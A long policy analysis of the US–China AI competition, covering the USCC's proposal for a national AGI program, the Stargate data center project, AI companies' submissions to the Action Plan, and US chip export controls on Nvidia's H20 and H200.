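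The commissioners' findings do not by themselves show that AGI should be the goal or that the government should run the program. The commissioners judged that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, and that China was having "mixed success" in AI. They did argue that whichever country led in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favor, but that supports competing with China in AI generally.

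Lovely also pointed out that the definition of AGI contradicts itself. The commissioners defined it as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of the definition but not the second, so officials could not tell when the program had succeeded. He listed technical mistakes too, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of the company OpenAI as a "closed model".

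He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and was used to justify a large military buildup. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

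The comparison is fair as a warning about acting on claims that nobody has checked, but a government's intention to build AGI is much harder to observe than its number of missiles. The cases also differ because the missile gap was a claim that the United States had fallen behind, whereas the commissioners thought it was ahead in AI models.

One reader of Lovely's essay agreed that China had probably not been racing but thought Lovely's case was weak. The reader argued that a 2017 plan revealed little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, because almost everyone had changed their views of AI since 2017. The reader also thought the technical mistakes did not matter much, since AGI would be enormously important whether or not the commissioners understood the details. Lovely replied that a commission making such a proposal should have found evidence if it existed, and that the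 mistakes were a reason to take the rest of the report less seriously.

The reader was right about the 2017 plan. Lovely's reply is stronger on the burden of proof, because the commissioners were the ones asking for a national program. They had received classified briefings, so they might have known something they could not publish. But Kuiken's later defense suggests that the proposal did not rest on secret evidence.

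Kuiken gave that defense to Axios in February 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American developers with R1, a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American models. He said he had told his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and that they should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected.

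It is sensible to argue that a government that waits for proof may act too late, and R1 showed that Chinese companies could get close to the frontier quickly. But R1 did not show that the Chinese state had a program to build AGI, and no evidence could correct an assumption that China may always be ahead of the evidence. A race could also create the danger it was meant to address. Lovely's reader thought that China was probably then deciding whether to race, based partly on what it thought the United States intended.

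Axios also asked about the risk of humans losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability". He acknowledged the risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way. His answer addresses which government should have AGI, but who built the system would matter much less if nobody could control it. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said he would worry more if the United States were complacent while China surged ahead.

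### A different approach in the House

Four weeks after the USCC published its proposal, the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence released a report that did not include such a project. Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had set up the task force with 12 members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led it.

The December 2024 report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence made 89 recommendations on subjects including privacy, civil rights, education, healthcare and energy. The members also wanted American leadership in AI, but they advised Congress to proceed in small steps, rely on each industry's existing regulators, and protect people from harm. On military AI, they recommended oversight of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons and support for international cooperation.

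Politicians from both parties could therefore agree on AI policy without making a race to AGI its main purpose. The task force and the USCC had different jobs, which explains some of the contrast. Johnson had helped create the task force and appointed a member of the USCC, and he could consistently want both kinds of advice. But the task force's members were in Congress and would have to vote on any new program, and they did not ask for one like the program the USCC had proposed.

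### Genesis and the Manhattan Project

By November 2025, when the USCC published its 28 recommendations for the year, Congress had not created the AGI program, and the program was no longer among the public recommendations. One recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology, was classified. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, asked Kuiken about it. Kuiken referred him to the classified annex but said that the commission had been "way ahead of the curve" on AGI. Schneider replied that government action had proved unnecessary because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism handled it for you".

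On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order also described a race for global technology dominance. It required the Energy Department to build a platform that would combine the supercomputers of its national laboratories with federal scientific data, AI models and automated experiments. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific problems in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

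Genesis resembles the commission's proposal in its comparison with the Manhattan Project and its plans to work with AI companies. But its goal is to use AI for scientific research, and the order does not mention AGI. Trump did not assign it a DX rating and could not provide the new money the commissioners had requested from Congress, so the department had to work within its available funds.

The order therefore uses the Manhattan Project analogy without carrying out the commission's recommendation. Trump's advisers may not have taken the analogy from the commission, since some of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Los Alamos, began as part of that project. The program itself more likely came from the Action Plan, which called for the world's best scientific datasets. Genesis could also succeed if judged by absolute outcomes, since a better treatment for a disease would help Americans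 even if Chinese scientists found one just as good.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Miller described a "nightmare scenario" in which China was the first to achieve AGI or another enormous breakthrough, such as a cure for cancer. Schneider said that if China cured cancer, "hats off to them". Miller answered that he wanted somebody to find a cure but did not want China to control its supply. That worry is reasonable, since a government could withhold a drug in a dispute. But it is a narrower problem than China being first, and other countries could solve it by learning to make the drug themselves.

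### From AGI to open models and data

In 2025 the commissioners still described technology as a race, but the most ambitious public version of that race was now for quantum computing instead of AGI. They asked Congress to adopt "Quantum First" by 2030 as a national goal. For the purposes of the recommendation, they presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break encryption and was probably hiding its most advanced work. They explicitly labeled this as a presumption, unlike in the AGI proposal, so readers could judge it for themselves.

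They also asked for a task force on robots and other autonomous systems. Its tasks, divided among several departments, would include speeding up military use, retraining workers displaced by automation, and coordinating with allies on arms control for autonomous weapons. They recommended renting out access to the most powerful AI chips instead of selling them abroad.

In March 2026 the commission published *Two Loops*, a paper by its analyst Ngor Luong that fits poorly with Helberg's claim about China. The paper described a Chinese strategy of spreading AI throughout the economy, with less emphasis on a single breakthrough model. Most Chinese developers release open-weight models. By the time of the paper, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

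Luong's two loops explain why this could work. In the digital loop, cheap open models attract users and developers, who improve the models and so attract more users. In the physical loop, factories and robots that run AI produce data about real work, which companies use to train better models for that work. American chip controls can slow the digital loop by making large models harder to train, but they do little to stop factories from collecting data.

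The paper also distinguishes AGI from what Chinese officials call "general AI". The Chinese term can be translated as either, but in official documents it means broadly capable AI that does not necessarily match human intelligence. An English reader could easily mistake a plan to use general AI in manufacturing for a plan to build AGI.

The paper's spending figures also support this. By one estimate, four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate put the Chinese figure at $98 billion. Luong left open whether China preferred its strategy or had adopted it because it lacked chips. If chips were the reason, Chinese companies might pursue AGI more directly once they had enough.

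Luong still described the two countries as being in a contest that would shape the balance of power for decades, but the way a country might win had changed. Even if American companies kept the best models, they could lose users to cheaper Chinese ones, along with the chance to set technical standards. A government program to reach AGI first would not necessarily prevent that.

Kuiken's priorities had moved in this direction by August 2026. After a commission study of how China was turning data into an economic asset, he called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news article drawing on a Reuters report. The month before, he had led the commission's first delegation to China in seven years, and he complained that many of the meetings it wanted had not taken place. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology,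 said that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy, so Chinese companies have little to gain from speaking frankly to it. That makes it harder for the commissioners to learn what those companies are trying to build.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has one chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control the AI stack. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarized the report's 30 recommendations without mentioning an AGI program. The commissioners wanted independent security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure. They also proposed requiring data brokers to get people's consent before selling or sharing their personal information, which would protect Americans' privacy regardless of any effect on China's progress in AI.

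## Stargate and the companies' use of the race with China

Two months after the USCC asked Congress to fund a race to AGI, private companies announced a plan to build the data centers that such a race would need. Trump presented the plan, called the Stargate Project, at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank joined him.

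OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank, describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Masayoshi Son as chairman. The first equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

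### Private money and a presidential announcement

The initial $100 billion was to be private capital, as Nolan (2025) explained in *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* Elon Musk, a Trump ally with his own AI company, said that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured". According to Quartz, Altman replied that Musk was wrong.

Trump said he planned to use emergency declarations so that the companies could easily generate electricity at their own sites (*Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2025). He promised no federal money. Defense One (2025) noted that he took credit for organizing the project without saying what role the government might have in it.

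Son told Trump, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won." But Ellison said at the same event that ten buildings were already going up in Abilene, Texas. Quartz also cited a news report from the previous March that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a data center called "Stargate" that would cost up to $100 billion. Trump's election may have made the project larger, but it can't explain why the companies started building.

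The companies and the president also described the project's purpose differently. The companies promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and to protect the national security of America and its allies. They did not name China, and they said the project would benefit "the entire world". Trump said, "China is a competitor, and others are competitors." He later said that the money would normally have gone to other countries, "in particular, China". He gave no evidence for this, and the buildings in Abilene suggest that at least some of the money would have gone to Texas anyway.

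Much of the discussion at the event was about medical uses of AI, which did not require a lead over China. Trump asked Altman how AI would help against disease, and Ellison described a future blood test for cancer and a personalized vaccine that robots could make in about 48 hours.

Two of Stargate's four funders were foreign, SoftBank from Japan and MGX from Abu Dhabi, although Trump called the project "all made in the U.S.A." Foreign funding makes sense if the aim is to have the data centers on American soil, where the government can regulate and protect them, but less sense if dominance also means not depending on others. The relationship with Abu Dhabi soon ran in both directions, as the Gulf chip deals of 2025 included a "Stargate UAE".

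### Data centers as a measure of the lead

Officials can count data centers more easily than they can rank AI models, and a president can announce a project's price and its power requirement in gigawatts. By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) was telling the White House's science office that keeping the American lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

However, adding data centers does not bring a proportional gain in what AI can do. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote in the company's submission on the Action Plan that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Under a logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in resources brings the same gain, so going from $10 billion to $100 billion would improve a model only as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion had. A country with twice its rival's computing power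 would therefore have only a somewhat better model.

Lehane also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If so, a rival with a tenth of the computing power could offer the same service about a year later. Extra data centers would still give a temporary lead and let more people use the models. Lehane's case for building them depends on his claim that the economic value of intelligence rises far faster than intelligence itself. He gave no evidence for this claim, which would make even a small lead very valuable if true.

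### Two orders on building data centers

Both Biden and Trump treated data centers as part of the race. Biden's Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), issued on January 14, 2025, calls for building data centers in time to stay ahead of competitors who "are racing to take the lead". Trump's Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which replaced it on July 23, describes plans to "vault the United States further into the lead".

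Biden offered companies federal land on strict terms. The Defense and Energy Departments were each to look for at least three sites, choose developers by the end of June 2025, and aim for data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027. A developer would have to:

- obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour
- pay all the costs, including new transmission lines and a market rent
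- agree to let the AI Safety Institute evaluate models developed or run at the site
- report who had invested in the project, and exclude investors whom officials considered a security risk
- plan to make some spare computing power available to startups and small firms.

Officials would also consider wages, local pollution and the effect on other customers' electricity bills when choosing among proposals. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) said the construction would not impose "any new costs on American families". The order's terms applied only to federal land, so they would not have covered a private site such as Abilene, or MGX's investment in it.

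Trump's order has none of these lease terms. It tells the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for large projects. This support could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces. A data center can qualify in several ways, including by adding more than 100 megawatts of demand or having a sponsor that commits at least $500 million. The support depends on Congress because the order is subject to available funds.

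The two presidents also favored different energy sources. Biden's definition of clean energy includes wind, solar and nuclear power, but allows fossil fuels only where plants capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Trump's list of equipment that qualifies for help includes gas turbines and coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but does not mention wind or solar.

Trump asked agencies for more categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of project from detailed environmental review. He also told them to presume that funding less than half of a project's cost does not give the government enough control over it to trigger such a review.

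At the Stargate event, a reporter asked Trump whether he would rescind Biden's order opening federal land to data centers. He said he wouldn't, because it sounded like something he would like. Six months later he revoked the order but kept the offer of land. The race with China gave both presidents a reason to build quickly, but the conditions they attached probably depended more on their views on climate, labor and regulation.

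### What had been built by late 2026

By late 2026, Stargate was a group of large construction sites. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* valued active data center construction across Texas at nearly $90 billion, led by the Abilene campus. Another site was under construction in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected that by the end of 2028 the site would have computing power equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100s, chips widely used for AI.

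Construction was well underway at a third campus, Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas, when the state approved its new gas plant on November 19, 2026. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter that the permit covers 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts. An earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the campus needs. Texas granted the new permit just after a two-month pause in approvals, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned on another pause. Trump's order could do little about either pause because it governs federal permits.

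OpenAI was also planning a data center campus in Ohio with SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reported that Nvidia would invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guarantee a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, put the capacity of what appears to be the same site at 10 gigawatts rather than 8. Nvidia sells the chips used in such data centers, so it was helping to finance demand for its own products.

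It is unclear whether the Ohio campus counts toward the $500 billion. The January 2025 statement described one new company that would do the investing, but Vantage Data Centers is building Frontier, Oracle owns the chips in New Mexico, and OpenAI is leasing the Ohio site. "Stargate" now looks more like a name for much of OpenAI's computing supply than a single fund, so it is hard to say how much of the original pledge the partners have met. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), a Russian summary of a trade publication's report, said that the project faced serious risks and that its organizers still had to prove they could build infrastructure on the planned scale.

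### The reaction to DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day before the Stargate event. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. He also said it would be a good thing if companies could get the same results for less money. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to cut off AI trade and research with China, and House members from both parties proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices.

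R1 could support arguments both for and against Stargate. If a good model needed much less computing power than people had thought, the case for spending $500 billion was weaker. But if China had almost caught up, American companies had more reason to hurry.

OpenAI took the second view. Lehane wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models but mattered as "a gauge of the state of this competition", and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Anthropic (2025), in its submission on the Action Plan, used R1 to argue for government testing. It had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct threat to national security, but a later model with the same lack of safeguards might be. An American model like that would be just as dangerous,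 and Anthropic wanted the government to test both foreign and domestic models.

### What the companies asked for

Mintz (2025) reported that the White House received 8,755 comments on what the Action Plan should contain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used the administration's language. Anthropic wanted America to remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries". Google's submission (2025) quoted the goal of "global AI dominance" from Trump's January order. OpenAI quoted the same order but left out the word "AI", which changed the goal to "America's global dominance". The companies were answering a request Trump's officials made under that order, so their wording is weak evidence of what they believed.

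Their main requests compare with the final plan as follows.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centers and power lines | All three | Included |
| More use of AI by federal agencies, with simpler purchasing | All three | Included |
| Federal testing of powerful models for security risks | Anthropic; OpenAI, if voluntary | Included, through CAISI |
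| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI and Google | Partly included, as pressure through federal funding |
| Tighter controls on chips | Anthropic | Partly included: tracking and enforcement, but no ban on Nvidia's H20 chip |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI and Google | Not included |
| A target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Not included |
| Loans, guarantees and government purchases for data centers | OpenAI | Not in the plan, but in Order 14318 the same day |

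Trump sided with the companies on copyright in a speech on the day the plan came out. He said AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from, and that China wasn't doing so.

A match between a request and the plan does not prove influence. OpenAI itself credited the administration with already proposing the loans and guarantees. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 recommended actions in the plan, so almost any long submission would overlap with it somewhere. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. Bajraktari's *Winning the AI Race* found the plan closely aligned with the advice of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the advocacy group he runs.

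### Lobbying or shared concern

One reading is that the companies used China to justify asking for things they wanted anyway. Meyer (2025) expresses this view in the headline *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies had no "fair use" right to copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument is weak because American companies without that right could still buy licences, which would raise their costs but not cut them off from the data. Lehane also told Fox Business, in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, that the United States was winning on talent and chips, so a disadvantage in data alone would hardly settle the race.

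Google cited the race with China in arguing to keep a process for challenging patents that the government had granted by mistake. It warned that foreign owners could use such patents to block American AI, and noted that the number of American patents granted to Chinese entities had risen by more than 30 percent in a year. The process may well be worth keeping, but it would also help Google in disputes with American patent owners.

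The companies' advice on exports also fitted their businesses. In their submissions, all three discussed Biden's "diffusion rule", which limited sales of advanced chips to most countries. Google, which sells cloud services around the world, objected that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top one, which would have opened more markets to American AI. Anthropic, which sells no chips, wanted to tighten the rule and stop sales of the H20 chip to China, where Anthropic's competitors could use it. All three presented their advice as a way to preserve the American lead.

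The companies may instead have shared the government's concern. Some of Anthropic's requests support this reading, because they could have cost the company money or limited its freedom. Anthropic said developers should have to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks, and it asked the government to encourage companies to disclose more about their testing and security. It still wanted transparency standards after the plan came out. OpenAI's offer to cooperate on testing is weaker evidence, because it asked for protection from state laws in return.

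A company's executives may sincerely fear a Chinese lead and still notice it most when it supports something they want. Altman's September 2026 warning against recklessness is hard to explain if the race was only a lobbying tool for him. But by then the Hugging Face attack had given OpenAI more reason to want the government's help.

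## Export controls and the choice between denying chips and selling them

Officials, like the AI companies, have disagreed about whether tighter or looser limits on chip exports would preserve the American lead. Biden's advisers argued that the United States would stay ahead by denying advanced chips to China. Trump's advisers kept many of Biden's restrictions but argued that the country would win by selling as much American technology as possible. By the end of 2025, this included selling some powerful chips to China.

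### Biden's case for the largest possible lead

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the case for denial three weeks before the first chip rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the government had previously used a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain technologies. He now wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic chips, which do the calculations, and memory chips, which hold the data.

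Under a sliding scale, a chip can be exported once American companies' newest chips are far enough ahead of it. If the aim is the largest possible lead, as Sullivan's was, the limit can stay fixed while American chips improve, so Chinese buyers fall further behind every year. That aim also sets no point at which the lead is big enough, which makes it hard to say when another restriction would do more harm than good.

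Sullivan argued that advances in computing were driving military modernization as well as economic growth. He said the sanctions imposed on Russia earlier that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and concluded that export controls could weaken an adversary as well as protect American technology. But China's electronics industry is far larger than Russia's, so China has a much better chance of eventually making the technology it cannot buy.

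### How the performance threshold works

The Commerce Department's rules of October 7, 2022 required a licence to send a chip to China if it exceeded two limits. The first was on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The second was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved.

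Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying operations per second by bit length gives roughly the same score at either length. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16, or 15,824, which is more than three times the limit.

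Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with the same processing performance but slower connections to other chips. Since a chip had to exceed both limits to need a licence, Nvidia could sell the H800 without one. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model underlying R1.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the limit on connections, so any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes these rules as closing loopholes in the 2022 controls. Officials also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold several small, efficient chips in place of one large one.

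Below the main limit, the new rules still covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a score of 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. The H20 was therefore 32 points below the score threshold in the first combination and about 0.3 below the density threshold in the second.

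The H20 also exposed a weakness in the score. When a model answers a user, the chip often spends more time reading the model from memory than calculating. The H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. It could therefore be the better chip for some of this work, even though its score was 15 percent of the H100's.

In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor, and of more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 companies and other organizations to a trade blacklist. The rules did not cover Nvidia's H20, which contained high-bandwidth memory, because Nvidia sold the memory as part of a finished product.

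### The Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, Biden's officials extended chip licensing to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule. Their aim, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions. The rule treated three groups of countries differently:

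- The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain and Japan, could obtain chips with few limits.
- China, Russia and about 20 other places, mostly under American arms embargoes, could obtain almost none.
- All other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, had a national cap of 790 million performance points through 2027. Dividing by the H100's score gives about 50,000 of those chips.

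Small orders did not count toward the cap, and companies with approved, secure data centers could exceed it. American cloud companies could get approval to build in many countries, but they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country. The rule would therefore have influenced where the world's largest data centers were built, as well as who owned the chips.

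The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the developer of a closed model has not published them. Without this control, a country that could not buy enough chips to train such a model might have obtained a finished one. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.

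Biden's officials worried that Chinese companies would get American chips through third countries, a reasonable concern given the smuggling that later came to light. But the caps also limited countries that were not rivals. Poland, a NATO member, was in the same group as Saudi Arabia. The risk that capped countries would turn to non-American suppliers was still small, because Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was struggling to supply its customers at home.

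### Selling to the Gulf

Trump administration officials announced on May 13, 2025, that they would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. They argued that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*.

They also took a harder line on Chinese chips. The Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls (Snyder, 2025, *BIS rescinds Biden Administration's AI diffusion export control rule*). The department also warned of penalties for letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. Foreign customers would thus find it easier to buy from Nvidia and riskier to buy from Huawei.

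On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia at the start of a tour of the Gulf. Nvidia said it would supply 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, with several hundred thousand to follow over five years. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president announced an AI campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed the country the equivalent of about 50,000 older chips over almost three years.

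David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defended such sales by defining the race as a contest for market share. He argued that the United States would have won if people around the world were using American chips and models in five years, and lost if they were using Huawei's and DeepSeek's. This standard still judges the United States relative to its rivals, but it measures the lead by customers rather than by the best available technology. A data center in Abu Dhabi full of Nvidia chips is a gain by Sacks's measure, whereas the Diffusion Rule counted it toward a cap.

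Members of Congress from both parties worried that the chips, or access to them, would reach China. G42, the Emirati company at the center of the Abu Dhabi project, had used Huawei equipment but had agreed to remove it. Sacks replied that the risk of smuggling was exaggerated, because modern AI servers weigh about two tons and an inspector could count them. Officials were still slow to issue licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, or the equivalent, far fewer than the numbers announced in May.

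The decision to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule also left unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries still needed licences for advanced chips. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that they did, under a requirement dating from 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips American companies had exported through this gap in the intervening year. The guidance let data centers keep using the chips they already had.

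### An order to export the whole stack

Trump acted on Sacks's idea of market share on July 23, 2025, the day the Action Plan appeared. His order on AI exports gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from groups of companies. Each group had to offer a full package of chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming. It also had to name the countries or regions it wanted to sell to.

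Companies whose packages officials selected could seek federal loans, loan guarantees and help from American diplomats. They still had to comply with export controls, so the order did not give them a right to sell any particular chip. Trump presented the program as a way to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The packages would make those countries more dependent on the United States instead, a risk that Chilukuri thought would worry them.

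A package of this kind might well benefit its buyers. A government could get a working AI system for its hospitals without assembling it from dozens of suppliers. But the order called for companies to show how a package would promote American technology, and included no test of whether patients in the buying country were better off.

### The H20 and the argument for dependence

Trump's policy on selling chips to China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, citing the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chip in supercomputers. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds, which closed a gap left by controls based on a processing score. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in unsold inventory and purchase commitments.

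In July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China would get only America's fourth-best chip, and that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

His argument depends mainly on software. Developers write much of their AI code for Nvidia's CUDA, a set of programming tools that works only with the company's chips, so switching to Huawei means rewriting and retesting that code. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they have little reason to switch, and Huawei loses the income and the users who would help it fix its software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* supports part of this, describing the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It concludes that, for at least a few years, Chinese developers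 will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

Selling the chips does not necessarily give the United States power over China. Washington could use China's dependence on them only by threatening to stop sales, and every such threat would give Beijing a reason to support Huawei. The April ban had just shown how quickly sales could stop. China could also let its companies use Nvidia's chips for urgent work while it subsidized a replacement. The sales would then help Chinese AI developers immediately without preventing the growth of a Chinese supplier.

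Security analysts also objected that the H20 was too capable to sell to China. Twenty of them, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick that the chip was well suited to running advanced models and that the Chinese military could benefit from it. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, argued similarly.

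In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the relevant chip sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the Constitution bans export taxes and the 2018 export control law bans licence fees. It also weakened the security argument for the original ban. A payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger the H20 posed to Americans in Chinese hands, and without such a danger there had been little reason to require a licence.

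Beijing largely settled the matter by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. Regulators first summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain whether the chip contained hidden means of tracking it or switching it off, which Nvidia denied. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Lutnick's remark about addiction reportedly offended Chinese leaders and may have helped persuade them to refuse a chip that many Chinese companies wanted.

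### The H200 and the return of the sliding scale

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100 and faster memory. The permission did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials had previously presumed they would deny applications to sell such chips to China. Now they would review each application individually if the chip scored less than 21,000 and had total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Nvidia's published specifications compare with these limits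 as follows.

| Chip | Processing score (approximate) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Within the 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

This policy was close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. Chinese customers could apply to buy a chip with nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20 because American customers had something better. Both Sullivan and Trump's officials wanted the United States to keep a lead, but Trump's officials were willing to accept a lead of about one generation.

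A seller had to show that its exports would not delay American orders. It also had to show that their total performance would not exceed half that of its shipments to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Of these rules, that cap came closest to quantifying an acceptable lead. But it counted only new licensed sales, not chips that Chinese companies made, smuggled or rented abroad.

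The seller also had to confirm that no military or intelligence user would receive the chips, and describe how the buyer would keep such users from accessing them remotely. These conditions would be difficult to enforce, because an American official can inspect a shipment before it leaves but cannot easily check who is using a data center in China two years later.

The 25 percent payment, mentioned in the subtitle of Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*, took a different legal form from the earlier 15 percent payment. The government would charge a tariff when chips made in Taiwan entered the United States on their way to China. Taxing an import avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, even if the importer plans to re-export the product.

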